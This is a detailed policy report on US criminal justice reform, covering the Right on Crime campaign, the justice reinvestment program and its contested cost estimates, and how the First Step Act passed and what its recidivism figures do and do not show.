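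The foundation's records from the time show that Right on Crime began in 2010. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *2010 Annual Summary* (2010) lists it among that year's new projects, and the foundation's *2011 Annual Report* (2011) calls 2011 its first full year. On December 1, 2010, Right on Crime (2010) announced a launch in Washington two weeks later, and it afterward confirmed the launch had taken place on December 15. Levin led the work and developed the initiative with colleagues in the summer of 2010, according to his biography at the Vera Institute, a justice research group.

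Levin therefore founded the campaign in 2010, after the 2007 Texas reforms that inspired it. Nolan recruited most of its famous supporters, which may be why some writers credit him with the whole project.

### How the campaign gathered its signatures

After 2007 Levin began hearing from conservatives in other states. His foundation belonged to the State Policy Network, which links free-market think tanks across the country. According to Dagan and Teles, he was the only full-time crime analyst at any of them. He answered colleagues' questions, wrote articles and policy briefs with them and spoke at their conferences. Eventually he decided to turn this work into a campaign.

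When Nolan heard about the plan, he offered Levin his contacts. He first brought in members of his informal working group, including Keene, Viguerie and Norquist, and then other prominent conservatives. Two days before the launch, the foundation was already advertising the signatures of Newt Gingrich and Edwin Meese (Grits for Breakfast, *TPPF launches 'Right on Crime' campaign*, 2010). William Bennett, the first President Bush's drug czar, had signed by the launch, according to an ACLU staff member who attended. Other early signers included Perkins; Asa Hutchinson, a former head of the Drug Enforcement Administration; and John DiIulio, the political scientist who had once championed tough sentencing.

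About 45 journalists attended the launch at Norquist's headquarters, where Rollins, Levin, Nolan, Norquist and Keene formed the panel. Jeb Bush, the former governor of Florida, signed the campaign's statement of principles in 2011 (Conservative Daily News, *Jeb Bush Signs Right On Crime Statement of Principles*). Leaders of state-level think tanks joined over the following years, as did a group that included two former state attorneys general (Right on Crime, *Former State Attorneys General Commit to Cost-Effective Criminal Justice Reform*).

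Earlier signers helped to introduce later ones. When the veteran conservative commentator L. Brent Bozell signed, Right on Crime published a statement from Ken Cuccinelli, one of the former attorneys general, that reform was "critically important to who we are as conservatives." This was almost pure identity vouching, since Cuccinelli described what kind of person supports reform and offered no evidence about prisons.

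Right on Crime's *Statement of Principles* now has more than 90 signers. They agree to six propositions:

- The justice system should measure its results and answer for them.
- Victims' views should have priority in deciding punishment.
- Corrections should emphasize public safety, work, restitution and treatment.
- Families, charities and religious groups should help reform people who will return to society.
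- Funding should reward agencies for results, so that the system doesn't grow when it fails.
- Criminal law should cover only conduct that is blameworthy or threatens public safety.

The statement contains no target for the prison population and no call to support any particular bill. It also affirms that prisons are needed for dangerous offenders and career criminals. A signer could accept all six points and still oppose every reform in their own state.

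This vagueness made it easy to sign, and the organizers needed only signatures. Nolan told Dagan and Teles that the aim was an atmosphere in which "amongst conservatives, there would be total legitimacy." Most of the politicians on the list had left office and no longer had to fear a primary, so they were lending their reputations to legislators who still did.

### What the staff did in the states

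Levin testified to legislatures in Nevada, Kansas, Wisconsin and California as well as Texas. His colleagues spoke at think tanks in other states and promoted the Texas results in the press. National media mentioned Right on Crime more than 200 times in 2011.

Levin and Nolan also worked through the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a network of conservative state legislators that had promoted mandatory minimum sentences in the 1990s. Michael Hough, a friend of Nolan's, took charge of ALEC's work on criminal justice in 2007. Within a few years Hough, Nolan and Madden had persuaded ALEC to publish model bills that would reduce prison populations, based on proposals from the Pew Charitable Trusts. In late 2011 the foundation presented its own model bill, on financial incentives in juvenile justice, to an ALEC task force.

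Right on Crime often cites a figure of 38 states, the number in which it says it "has advocated for proven reforms." This is easy to misread as the number of states that changed their laws. Its newsletter page mentions "legislative work in 38 states" and state directors in 16, while *Media Resources* describes active work in 14. The larger number seems to be a running total of states where staff have done some advocacy, which could range from testifying once to drafting a bill. The pages that cite the figure don't name the 38 states.

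Even where a law passed, it's hard to say how much credit the campaign deserves. In its 2011 announcement about Jeb Bush, the campaign mentioned ten states whose reforms that year were "aligned" with its principles, but several of those states were also getting analytical help from Pew or the CSG Justice Center. Schoenfeld calls Pew the movement's "hidden captain" and writes that it provided resources to launch Right on Crime itself. On this evidence, Levin's team more likely made the reforms safe for Republicans to support than designed them.

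By 2015 conservatives were backing a wide range of measures, including job training in prisons, time off sentences for rehabilitation, and rules to stop officials from sending people back to jail on technicalities (The Marshall Project, *How the Right Got Religion on Justice*, 2015).

### Can an argument about cost reach people convicted of violence?

Marie Gottschalk, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, is the best-known skeptic. Schoenfeld summarizes her book *Caught: The Prison State and the Lockdown of American Politics* as arguing that a focus on costs is unlikely to create enough momentum to reduce imprisonment significantly.

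The problem is greatest with long sentences for violent crime. The Prison Policy Initiative, a research group that favors deep cuts in imprisonment, calculates that more than 40 percent of people in American prisons and jails are there for violent offenses. It argues that the country can't return to anything like its pre-1970s incarceration rates without changing how it responds to violence. Yet many reforms exclude these people from earlier parole or credit toward release.

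Arguments about cost work when the cheaper alternative seems at least as safe as prison. A legislator can accept that treating someone caught with drugs is a better use of money than imprisoning them. When the crime is murder or armed robbery, voters are thinking about punishment and danger, and saving $49 a day is unlikely to persuade them. The financial case for releasing old prisoners should be strong, because they are expensive to care for and relatively unlikely to commit new crimes. But the Prison Policy Initiative reports that their numbers are growing because of long sentences and exclusions from reform.

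Reformers have two answers. Levin argues that prisons are for holding violent offenders, so a policy that makes room for them is working as intended. This is consistent with everything he wrote in 2007, but by arguing it he concedes that his reforms were never meant to produce the reductions Gottschalk wants.

In a more ambitious reply, Dagan and Teles argue that appeals to cost and effectiveness had already prevented many thousands of unnecessary prison terms, and could lead some conservatives who distrust prisons as a government program to deeper criticism. They point out that in 2010 conservatives led the effort to narrow the gap between federal sentences for crack and powder cocaine, which had fallen hardest on Black defendants. They also quote Dunn, who wanted the justice system to secure liberty and promote justice between people instead of enforcing state power.

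The first part of this reply is convincing, since a person who never enters prison gains a great deal even if the total hardly falls. The second part has less support. Dunklee and Larsen (2015) argued in *Examining the Texas Prison Reform Model* that Texas was maintaining both mass incarceration and racial disparity eight years after its celebrated reforms. In a report on violent crime, the American Legislative Exchange Council (2025) still divided offenders much as Levin had in 2007, with a focus on dangerous people and programs for nonviolent ones. Gottschalk's prediction about long sentences has held up better than the reformers' hopes.

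### What Right on Crime advocates now

The campaign's emphasis has changed. In 2010 its stated purposes were to ensure public safety, shrink government and save taxpayers money. The Texas Public Policy Foundation now describes it as supporting solutions that lead to "less crime, fewer victims, and safer communities."

The foundation's proposals for the Texas session that opens in January 2027 show the mixture. One would protect defendants by requiring prosecutors to give grand juries any evidence that points to innocence. Another would put bail bondsmen under the state insurance department. A third targets "rogue prosecutors" who fail to prosecute serious crimes. In October 2025 Right on Crime published articles in favor of hiring people with criminal records, but also one on a Texas constitutional amendment "to Keep Violent Criminals Off Our Streets" by changing the bail rules.

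Reason's *Red States Are Reversing Criminal Justice Reform* reports that several Republican legislatures have lengthened sentences and restricted parole in response, they say, to rising crime and the excesses of progressive reformers. Louisiana is its starkest example. Right on Crime had access to the state's leaders there, as its own Scott Peyton served on Governor Jeff Landry's public safety transition council, but this did not save the earlier reforms.

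Right on Crime remains part of the wider coalition. In June 2025 it was one of 14 organizations, including the ACLU, Prison Fellowship and the liberal Center for American Progress, that endorsed shared principles for criminal justice policy. Durso (2025) reports that Princeton University's public affairs school and the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan policy organization, facilitated the talks that led to the principles.

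### Experts or endorsers?

Right on Crime mainly gathered endorsements. Most of its signers are former officials, activists, commentators and heads of think tanks, and only three are listed under "academics." Signing required no knowledge of sentencing or parole, and most signers kept working on other things.

It also built a small professional staff. By 2011 Levin's center had at least two other analysts, Vikrant Reddy and Jeanette Moll. Ballotpedia's 2015 list has 11 people, including a deputy director, three policy analysts and two communications staff. Madden, who had left the legislature, was a senior fellow. Right on Crime now reports having 14 policy analysts, researchers and legal experts. Some of its people have also joined official bodies. Brett Tolman, a former federal prosecutor who signed the principles and later joined the campaign, sat on a Texas House study committee in 2023.

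This is a respectable number of specialists for one campaign, though staff lists don't show how long people stayed in the field or whether Democrats trusted them. The specialists also seem to have learned on the job. In its account of the campaign's first full year, the foundation described media coverage, prominent supporters and model legislation, but didn't mention a fellowship or other training program.

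Levin's career is the best evidence that the approach can produce lasting expertise. He is now chief policy counsel at the Council on Criminal Justice, and the Council's *Marc Levin* credits him with a key role in developing the principles that the 14 groups endorsed. Both sides came to trust him as an expert, but before Right on Crime existed, the foundation had already hired him and he had spent five years learning the subject.

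## How did neutral technical help win reforms in states run by either party?

In a process called justice reinvestment, outside analysts studied a state's prison data free of charge and took the results to a group of officials from both parties, who chose the reforms themselves. Between 2007 and 2013, 27 states passed laws this way, including Georgia under a Republican governor and Arkansas under a Democratic one. The process clearly helped states pass laws, but how much those laws reduced imprisonment is still disputed.

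The name "justice reinvestment" comes from a 2003 proposal by Susan Tucker and Eric Cadora for states to imprison fewer people and spend part of the savings on schools, housing and jobs in the neighborhoods that most prisoners came from. As Sabol and Baumann (2019) explain in *Justice Reinvestment*, the American program instead put the savings into probation, treatment and other parts of the justice system.

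### From a request to a law

Three organizations provided most of the help. The Council of State Governments (CSG) Justice Center supplied analysts from the beginning, as it did in Texas. The Pew Charitable Trusts paid for much of the early work through its Public Safety Performance Project, and in 2009 it began sending its own staff, starting with South Carolina. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, a grantmaking office in the US Justice Department, contributed money and helped choose the states. Congress gave the program its own budget in 2010.

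A state had to ask for help and show that its prison numbers and costs were rising and that its leaders were committed to reform. Pew and the Bureau assessed each request separately. Pew's staff described what usually happened next in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with the Pew Public Safety Performance Project (PSPP)* (2015):

- **Late spring or early summer:** Pew and state leaders exchanged letters and announced the project. A working group brought together officials from both parties and all three branches of government.
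- **Late summer and early fall:** Analysts worked out which offenses and decisions were filling the prisons, and briefed the group on research and on other states' reforms.
- **Late fall and early winter:** The group compared options, using forecasts of how each would change the prison population, and agreed on recommendations for a bill.
- **Late winter and early spring:** Analysts helped the bill through the legislature. They answered members' questions, recalculated its effects as members proposed amendments, met with police and looked for favorable press coverage.

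After the bill passed, the CSG Justice Center and the Vera Institute of Justice helped the state carry it out, reinvest savings and measure the results, with money from the Bureau.

In Arkansas, the analysts found that 55 percent of prisoners were staying an average of 6.2 months past the date when the state would normally have paroled them. The state had not recorded a reason for most of these delays. A 2011 law required the parole board to report how often it held hearings on time, which Pew forecast would free 967 beds in the first year. The law also let people on parole earn two days' credit for each day of good behavior (a forecast 396 beds) and made judges justify unusual sentences on the same form they used to record them (674 beds). A legislator could support all three changes as repairs to a badly run agency without taking a position on whether sentences were too harsh.

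In 2015 Utah's Senate voted 23–0 and its House 67–2 for a package that Pew had helped develop. The package was designed to make drug possession a misdemeanor and limit prison time for breaking parole rules.

### How $25 million became $29 a year

Open Philanthropy (2014), a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, tried to estimate what this help achieved per dollar when it recommended a $3 million grant to Pew's project. It calculated that Pew and the Bureau had together spent at most $25 million helping states develop reforms. The 27 states that passed laws had 780,000 prisoners at their peak in 2010. Pew's forecasts implied that reform would leave a state with an average of 11 percent fewer prisoners than it would otherwise have had, and Open Philanthropy assumed the effect would last ten years.

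- 780,000 × 11% = 85,800 fewer people in prison at any one time
- 85,800 × 10 years = 858,000 years of imprisonment averted
- $25 million ÷ 858,000 = about $29 per year averted

Open Philanthropy described this as a rough check on whether the grant could compete with other uses of its money. The calculation also assumed that none of the reforms would have happened without outside help, which is very unlikely. The governors of Georgia and Arkansas both wanted reform before they dealt with Pew. A Georgia legislator, Jay Neal, said a bill would probably have passed anyway, though a weaker one that relied less on data. An Arkansas official thought his state would otherwise have changed its laws haphazardly. Pew had recommended both men as interviewees, and the Arkansas official's wife had led work on the reform for a public relations firm that Pew hired.

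The help would look cheap even if it deserved credit for only a tenth of the forecast reduction. Each prisoner-year averted would then cost about $290, while states spent an average of almost $29,000 to hold a prisoner for a year in 2008. The more serious possibility is that the help had almost no effect. Most of the 11 percent reduction was expected growth that did not occur. In the states with forecasts, Pew expected prison populations to grow by 11 percent over five years without reform and to fall by 1.7 percent with it. Populations did fall by roughly that much, but growth also stopped in states that had received no intensive help. Open Philanthropy concluded that the data were consistent with the full 11 percent reduction and also with little or none.

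### Why the estimate fell about fivefold

Three years later, Open Philanthropy reviewed what its grant had added. About half of the money had supported Pew's national research, publications and conferences, whose value Open Philanthropy could not quantify. The other half had expanded work in five states where Pew would have been active anyway (Alabama, Alaska, Maryland, Nebraska and Utah). Open Philanthropy and Pew estimated that the extra money increased the impact there by about 10 percent. Across five states, that is equivalent to reform in half a state for $1.5 million, or a cost of $3 million per state.

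| Input | 2014 estimate | 2017 review | Effect on value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reform in one state | $925,000 | $3 million | 3.2 times lower |
| Average prison population of a state | 29,000 | 13,000 | 2.2 times lower |
| Forecast reduction in prisoners | 11% | 16% | 1.45 times higher |
| Combined | | | About 5 times lower |

If every other assumption from 2014 held, the cost would be about $145 per year of imprisonment averted. Most of the difference arises because the first estimate averaged the whole program's spending, while the second measured what additional money achieved in smaller states once Pew already had staff and other donors.

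Pew disagreed with parts of the analysis. According to Open Philanthropy's *May 2017 Update on Grant to Pew Charitable Trusts* (2017), Pew pointed out that the calculation left out additional states where the project and its partners had worked during the grant period. Open Philanthropy still considered Pew's help to states impressive, but it did not renew the grant. It had hired a criminal justice specialist and now preferred to invest in changing the wider political landscape. Pew replied that its partnerships with business, religious, crime-victim and conservative leaders had already helped to change that landscape.

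### Did the forecasts come true?

Pew's forecast for Arkansas was right for about a year. The prison population fell by 8.9 percent between 2011 and 2012, slightly more than predicted. Then police accused a man of murder who had stayed on parole despite repeated arrests, and the state's Board of Corrections tightened its rules in response. Arkansas's prison population rose by 18 percent in 2013, which Pew's staff called the largest increase in any state in 15 years. The legislature had not repealed anything, but much of the reform depended on officials' discretion, which they could just as easily use to reverse it.

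The Urban Institute, a research organization, assessed the program nationally under an agreement with the Bureau. Its first assessment covered 17 states and reported projected savings of $4.6 billion over five to eleven years. A later one covered 28 states and attributed $1.1 billion in savings or avoided costs to the reforms. The later figure drew on some actual results, and much of the projected period still lay ahead, so the lower figure does not by itself show that the forecasts failed.

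Results varied by state. The institute's case study *Ohio* records projected savings of $578 million over four years, but the prison population fell by only 2 percent, less than forecast. North Carolina did better, and its prison population fell by more than 5 percent in two years, against a forecast of 8 percent over six, according to *North Carolina* by LaVigne, Bieler and colleagues. The state closed five facilities and put $38 million into probation and treatment.

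The Urban Institute also found that by 2015, prison populations were lower than forecast without reform in 15 of the 18 states with enough data. By this measure, a state could imprison more people and still count as a success if the forecast had been even higher. Sabol and Baumann found no sign that the evaluators had checked how accurate the forecasts were. The institute was not fully independent either. It advised the organizations it was assessing, and its agreement let the Bureau review and approve its work. Pew, the CSG Justice Center and other providers also commented on the text of its report, *Reforming Sentencing and Corrections Policy* (2016).

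Comparisons with other states are less favorable to the program. Open Philanthropy found that assisted states did worse on average than the rest. They did 1.1 percentage points better when it excluded California and New York, where a court order and a change in policing, respectively, had cut prison numbers sharply. Sabol and Baumann extended the comparison to 2016 and found that prison populations fell faster in unassisted states, even without California. In 18 of the 35 states that had taken part by 2017, the prison population began falling before the state joined.

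Pew objects that such comparisons count its national influence against it. California, for example, borrowed an idea from Pew's work in Arizona and began paying counties to send fewer probationers to prison. Any resulting drop in California's prison population would make the program look worse by comparison. The objection is reasonable, but it makes Pew's claims harder to test.

A better test would compare groups within the same state. Sabol and Baumann describe an unpublished study by William Rhodes and colleagues that compared, in five states, people with less serious sentences, whom the reforms should have kept out of prison, with the next most serious group. In preliminary results, the reforms reduced imprisonment in some states but not in others, so the true average effect is probably above zero but well below 11 percent.

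The forecasts of savings were less reliable than the forecasts of prison numbers. Analysts often multiplied the expected drop in prisoners by the average cost of a prisoner, but about three-quarters of prison spending goes to salaries, debt and other fixed costs. Unless a state closes prisons and cuts staff, one fewer prisoner saves only about a fifth of the average cost. In Pennsylvania, the CSG Justice Center projected savings of $260 million, while state agencies expected $141.8 million over five years, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Justice Reinvestment Initiative I Reinvestments* (2019). The higher figure was for the original plan and the lower one was for the law as passed, so changes during negotiations may explain some of the difference.

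### The critics who invented the idea

In 2013 Tucker and Cadora joined the criminologist James Austin and seven others in criticizing what the pair's proposal had become, in a paper titled *Ending Mass Incarceration*. They credited the program with persuading state officials to even consider having fewer prisoners. But they warned that it could make the existing level of imprisonment permanent, because it aimed only to stop the number of prisoners from growing and seldom shortened sentences for serious crimes.

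They argued that much of the "averted" growth had never been likely. In Texas, the state's budget board had assumed too many prison admissions and too few releases on parole. Once it corrected both assumptions, its forecast of what would have happened without the 2007 reforms showed no growth. This supports Levin's warning at the time that the forecast was probably too high. In North Carolina, part of the expected decline came from moving about 1,200 people convicted of misdemeanors into local jails.

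Almost none of the savings reached the neighborhoods that Tucker and Cadora had in mind. Kansas planned new housing in a part of Wichita with many former prisoners, but the project stalled. Pennsylvania directed most of its expected savings to local law enforcement. Sabol and Baumann later confirmed that no state in the federal program had invested in neighborhood revitalization or anything else outside the justice system.

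The critics also thought the program could displace stronger reforms. West Virginia's Senate unanimously passed a bill in 2012 that would have reduced some drug crimes to misdemeanors and replaced arrest with a citation for most minor offenses. The bill stalled in the House. Its supporters hoped to pass it the following year, but then the justice reinvestment team arrived and the state adopted a plan without those measures. Under that plan, the state expected to have 7,418 prisoners in 2018, almost as many as the 7,531 it had in 2012.

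The providers replied that researchers had not agreed on which neighborhood investments reduce crime, while there was better evidence on supervising and treating offenders. One told interviewers, "we're not community redevelopment experts." They also argued that state corrections agencies needed to fix real weaknesses. Even a bolder program might not have produced enough money for neighborhoods. Sabol and Baumann cite an estimate that halving the prison population would save states about $10 billion after paying for treatment, or half a percent of their spending. Austin and colleagues conceded that comparing prison trends could be unfair to participating states, which may have faced faster growth, and left that question to outside evaluators.

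### Federal money in 2025 and 2026

Support in Congress protected the program for years. The Bureau's budget proposals for 2019 and 2020 included no money for it, but Congress provided $27 million for 2019, $28 million for 2020 and $33 million for 2021, according to the CSG Justice Center's *The Justice Reinvestment Initiative* (2021).

That protection has weakened. The White House again proposed ending the program in its 2026 budget. *DOJ Budget in Focus* (Solomon and Pearl, 2026) reports that Congress kept the program but cut its funding from $32 million to $19 million, while reducing the Justice Department's competitive and formula grants by only about 1 percent overall. In the same budget, members of Congress set aside a record $938 million for projects they requested, about 70 percent of it for police and prosecutors. Six months after the 2025 fiscal year ended, the department's main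 grantmaking office had awarded only about 44 percent of that year's funds. In April 2026 the White House proposed further large cuts to the department's grants for 2027.

Supporters say that 44 states have taken part and that the reforms have saved or avoided $3.2 billion in costs. The CSG Justice Center's *New Analysis Shows Major Reductions in Crime and Recidivism* reports that crime in those states fell by an average of 38 percent between 2008 and 2023, though it says the drop is hard to attribute to any single policy. Because only six states are left for comparison, the 38 percent figure mostly describes a national trend.

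### What did the analysts' neutrality rest on?

The analysts came by invitation, used the state's own data and let a bipartisan group choose the policies. Pew also tried to work in both Republican and Democratic states.

Another reason was that the program avoided the most divisive question. Providers promised to reserve prison space for people convicted of serious or violent crimes. In 2010 the CSG Justice Center, Pew and the Urban Institute all supported federal bills that would have made imprisoning violent offenders part of the program's top priority. Avoiding the question made it easier for the parties to cooperate, but it left the program with the same limit as Right on Crime's arguments about cost.

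The analysts wanted the bills to pass. Pew's board expected its staff to help states adopt reforms, and the people who forecast a bill's effects also effectively lobbied for it. Pew also supported conservative advocates and brought Right on Crime to Georgia, so Republican legislators there heard the analysis along with assurances from their own side. The laws are therefore evidence for combining analysis with advocacy, and we can't tell from them what neutral analysis would have achieved alone.

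### Did state officials learn to do the work themselves?

Some officials took up reform after receiving technical help, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Neal became interested at a Pew conference, when no one else in Georgia's legislature was championing reform, and later sponsored the bill. Pew's staff said that officials often took what they had learned into higher office, and the Urban Institute saw more demand for data among state officials. In November 2014, 322 officials from 35 states met to compare their experiences.

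A state that had learned to use outside analysis could still struggle to produce its own. When Georgia later tried to reform its support for released prisoners without Pew's help, its reform council struggled to design a proposal and had to hire a consultant Pew recommended. Austin and colleagues blamed the short engagements, which typically lasted about six months and left little local capacity to track the results. They also complained that federal money for follow-up had gone to the Vera Institute instead of local organizations.

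The most lasting expertise probably developed among the providers, whose analysts worked in one state after another under governors of both parties. Pew also recruited from the states, and by early 2015 it had hired the former director of Arizona's statistical analysis center and the former head of Oregon's criminal justice commission, who had worked with Pew on Oregon's reforms. Both parties can use such specialists, but the states had to keep asking for them. The CSG Justice Center has since advertised a resident analyst program to help corrections departments analyze their own data.

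## How did opponents on most issues pass the First Step Act, and has their alliance held?

The two sides passed the First Step Act by bargaining. The White House and its conservative allies wanted rehabilitation programs in federal prisons and a way for prisoners to earn an earlier move home. Civil rights groups wanted shorter sentences and opposed the first version of the bill because it didn't include them. The law that President Trump signed in December 2018 included both sets of changes, and no Democrat in Congress voted against it. The law has survived a steep rise in murders and two changes of president, but the alliance has not won another law of the same size.

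### What the law changed

The First Step Act mainly concerns the federal system. In 2017, that system held about 186,000 of the more than two million people behind bars nationwide, according to Shon Hopwood's *The Effort to Reform the Federal Criminal Justice System* (2019). Hopwood, a law professor who had served ten years in federal prison for bank robbery, informally advised the White House on the bill.

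The Congressional Research Service's *The First Step Act of 2018* describes these changes to sentencing:

| Situation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trafficking with one qualifying earlier conviction | At least 20 years | At least 15 years |
| Drug trafficking with two or more | Life | At least 25 years |
| Second gun charge in the same case | At least 25 years | 25-year minimum only after a conviction in an earlier case |
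| Low-level, nonviolent drug offense | Judges could go below the minimum for few people | Judges can do so for more people |
| Crack cocaine sentence from before a 2010 reform | 2010 rules did not apply | Prisoners can ask a court to apply them |

Only the last of these changes reached people who were already serving their sentences.

The law also lets prisoners earn credits for taking part in rehabilitation programs. They can earn up to 10 days for every 30 days of participation, or up to 15 if they have a low risk of reoffending. The Bureau of Prisons can use up to a year of credits to release someone early under supervision, and any further credits let the prisoner move earlier to a halfway house or home confinement. A final deportation order disqualifies a prisoner, as do dozens of offenses, including many violent and sexual crimes.

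Separately, prisoners who behave well now get 54 days off for each year of their sentence, up from about 47. The law restricts the shackling of pregnant women, bans solitary confinement for juveniles and requires the Bureau of Prisons to try to place people within 500 driving miles of home.

### Who wanted it, and why

Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and adviser, had seen his father go to federal prison. Members of Congress from both parties told Hopwood that Kushner did more than anyone to get the bill passed. He worked with Brooke Rollins, who had come to the White House from the Texas Public Policy Foundation, the think tank behind Right on Crime.

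Pat Nolan, by then at the American Conservative Union Foundation, argued in White House meetings that people leaving prison morally deserve a second chance, as Prison Fellowship and other religious groups had long maintained. Small-government conservatives added a practical case. The activist group FreedomWorks said in *Key Vote YES on the FIRST STEP Act, H.R. 5682* that the bill would improve public safety and save taxpayers money. The network of groups around the industrialist Charles Koch also lobbied for reform and had publicly objected to the Justice Department's tougher charging and sentencing policy.

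On the left, the ACLU and the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, cared most about racial disparities and mandatory minimum sentences. #cut50, led by the commentator Van Jones and the lawyer Jessica Jackson Sloan, wanted fewer people in prison and was willing to work with whichever party held the White House.

The Fraternal Order of Police and the US Chamber of Commerce also supported the final bill, according to an advocates' press release, *U.S. Senate Passes First Step Act With 87-12 Vote*. The bill required prisons to give staff a safe place to store their own guns, which may have helped win support from police groups. *The First Step Act and the Brutal Timidity of Criminal Law Reform* notes that the wider reform coalition included George Soros's foundations and Koch Industries.

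Many of the advocates had been in prison. Topeka Sam of #cut50 explained at a White House meeting why women in prison need free sanitary products, and the final law provides them. Kevin Ring, president of the sentencing reform group FAMM, had written mandatory minimum laws. He later went to prison over a lobbying scandal, and he told lawmakers what it was like to be separated from his children.

The bill's leading opponent was Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas who has said that the United States has an "under-incarceration problem." A conservative vote alert that TheBlaze published also argued against the bill, crediting the tougher sentences of the Reagan years with the fall in crime in the 1990s.

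### From a failed bill to 87 votes

Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, had opposed sentencing reform until he saw the states try it. In 2015 he and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the Sentencing Reform and Corrections Act, which would have shortened some mandatory minimums and created others. It had broad support in both parties, but Cotton and Jeff Sessions, then a senator from Alabama, helped stop it in 2016. Trump then made Sessions attorney general.

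Grassley and Durbin tried again in October 2017, and the committee approved their bill the following February. The White House meanwhile brokered a separate bill on prison programs and conditions. The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, recounts in *How the FIRST STEP Act Became Law* that Republican leaders thought conservatives would never accept changes to sentencing. The House passed the prison-only bill 360 to 59 on May 22, 2018.

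More than 100 civil rights groups had asked members of Congress to vote no, arguing in The Leadership Conference's *Vote "No" on The FIRST STEP Act* that the Bureau of Prisons already had the authority to make most of the changes. The Brennan Center feared that a weak first step would be "perhaps the only step." JustLeadershipUSA, a group led by former prisoners, objected that people sent home would have to wear electronic monitors. The ACLU (2018), which wanted a no vote, and FreedomWorks, which wanted a yes, both warned members that they would count the vote on their scorecards.

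Hopwood thinks the groups' refusal to back a prison-only bill had little effect, and he credits Grassley instead. Grassley had steered Trump's judges through his committee, so the White House owed him something, and he wanted sentencing reform in return. But Republicans had only 51 senators, and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Democrats who refused to back a prison-only bill therefore had leverage too, and civil rights groups gave them a reason to use it. Hopwood also fairly defends the House vote: without a bill already moving, there would probably have been nothing to add sentencing reform to.

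In November negotiators added four provisions from Grassley and Durbin's bill. In exchange, the reformers gave up most of the relief for current prisoners. Hopwood had argued for that relief at every meeting he attended, partly on behalf of friends still in prison, but it had too few votes. He supported the bill anyway because he saw no realistic chance of a better one soon.

The right won further concessions. Ted Cruz, who had helped block the earlier bill, supported this one after the Senate adopted his amendment expanding the list of crimes that disqualify prisoners from earning the credits. John Cornyn of Texas, the second-ranking Senate Republican, had sponsored the prison-only version but accepted the larger one. Hopwood thought the list of disqualifying crimes was bad for public safety, because violent offenders will also be released one day and now have less reason to complete a program.

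Different people vouched for the bill to different audiences. Kushner lobbied a skeptical Trump, and in August 2018 prominent conservatives wrote to assure him that the right would support the bill, including its sentencing changes. Grassley and Durbin reassured liberals, since their approval signaled that the compromise met the goals of their own bill. The ACLU and the Leadership Conference then switched sides and asked the House to pass it, while complaining that it would leave many people serving very long sentences.

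Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader, was reluctant to spend the Senate's last days of the year on the bill. Trump, Grassley, the Koch network and voters in his home state of Kentucky pressed him until he agreed. To save time, he put the text into an unrelated bill on ocean debris. Cotton and John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed amendments that would have disqualified more prisoners and required wardens to notify victims before releases. Supporters saw these as an attempt to split the coalition, and the Senate rejected them.

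The Senate passed the bill by 87 to 12 on December 18. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 271* shows that Republicans voted 38 to 12 in favor and that all 47 Democrats and both independents voted yes. The House agreed two days later, by 358 to 36.

### Does the low reoffending rate show that the law works?

By December 2026 the Bureau of Prisons had counted more than 68,000 releases under the Act, and courts had shortened 4,167 crack cocaine sentences. Earlier, when releases numbered about 44,000, the Brennan Center reported that 9.7 percent of those released had reoffended, compared with 46.2 percent of everyone who left federal prison in 2018.

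The Brennan Center notes that the two groups differ, and these differences make the comparison nearly useless as a measure of the law's effect. The Act disqualified almost 59,000 people from the credits because of their offenses. It lets low-risk prisoners earn credits faster, and those who join programs may be more motivated to stay out of trouble. A group selected this way would reoffend less than average even if the programs did nothing. Everyone released in 2018 has also had years in which to reoffend, while some of the 44,000 had only just left prison.

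The Sentencing Project (2023), which campaigns for shorter sentences, made a narrower comparison. It found that 13 percent of drug traffickers released under the Act had returned to prison or been rearrested, against 57 percent of those leaving state prisons. This comparison has similar problems, because the state figure covers a full three years, and state and federal prisons hold different kinds of drug offenders.

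A better test would follow people with similar offenses, ages and risk scores for the same length of time. A US Sentencing Commission study of an earlier reform, which Hopwood cites, came closer to this. It compared crack cocaine offenders released early under the 2010 changes with others who had served their full terms, and found that both groups reoffended at the same rate. That is good evidence that shorter sentences did no harm, but it does not show a benefit anywhere near as large as a drop from 46 percent to 10.

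Better data may not arrive soon. The Justice Department's obligation to report to Congress on the law's results expired in 2025, before the department could fully report reoffending rates, according to *Federal Prisons*, from Congress's audit office, the GAO. Criminal Legal News describes a study of prisoners from 2023 that linked the Act to modest reductions in time in prison.

### After the murder rate rose

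Murders rose by 29 percent in 2020, in Republican and Democratic cities, suburbs and rural areas. *Reform Nation*, sociologist Colleen Eren's history of the Act and its movement, describes how quickly the mood changed. Protesters demanded that cities "defund the police," but New York then elected a former police officer as mayor on a promise of public safety, and San Francisco voters recalled their reformist prosecutor. Eren still doubted that reform was finished. Only about 5 percent of Americans in 2022 called crime the country's most important problem, and commentators had already declared reform dead once, in 2016.

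Teles had been one of those worried that year. In an interview with David Frum (2016), *The Precarious New Republican Orthodoxy Crime*, he divided a party's positions into two kinds. "Anchored" positions are backed by an organized group that will punish any retreat, as social conservatives do on abortion. "Opportunistic" positions are part of the party's identity but have no such group behind them. Teles argued that conservative leaders had been able to change the party's position on crime because it was opportunistic, but that the new position had no anchor either, so rising crime or a politician like Trump could dislodge it.

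He was right that rising crime would leave politicians less room for reform. Trump promised a Second Step Act in 2019 to help former prisoners find work, and Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a broader Next Step Act. Neither became law. Several Republican states have lengthened sentences again.

Teles worried more about Washington than about states where reform was under way, though, and the federal law has held up better than some of those states' laws. One reason is probably that repeal would also need both houses and a president, so the gridlock that delayed the law for years now protects it. Teles also saw Trump as the main danger, but Trump signed the bill. Yet this partly supports Teles's larger point that the old conservative leaders were losing their authority, since Trump's approval counted most in 2018, and reformers reached him through his family.

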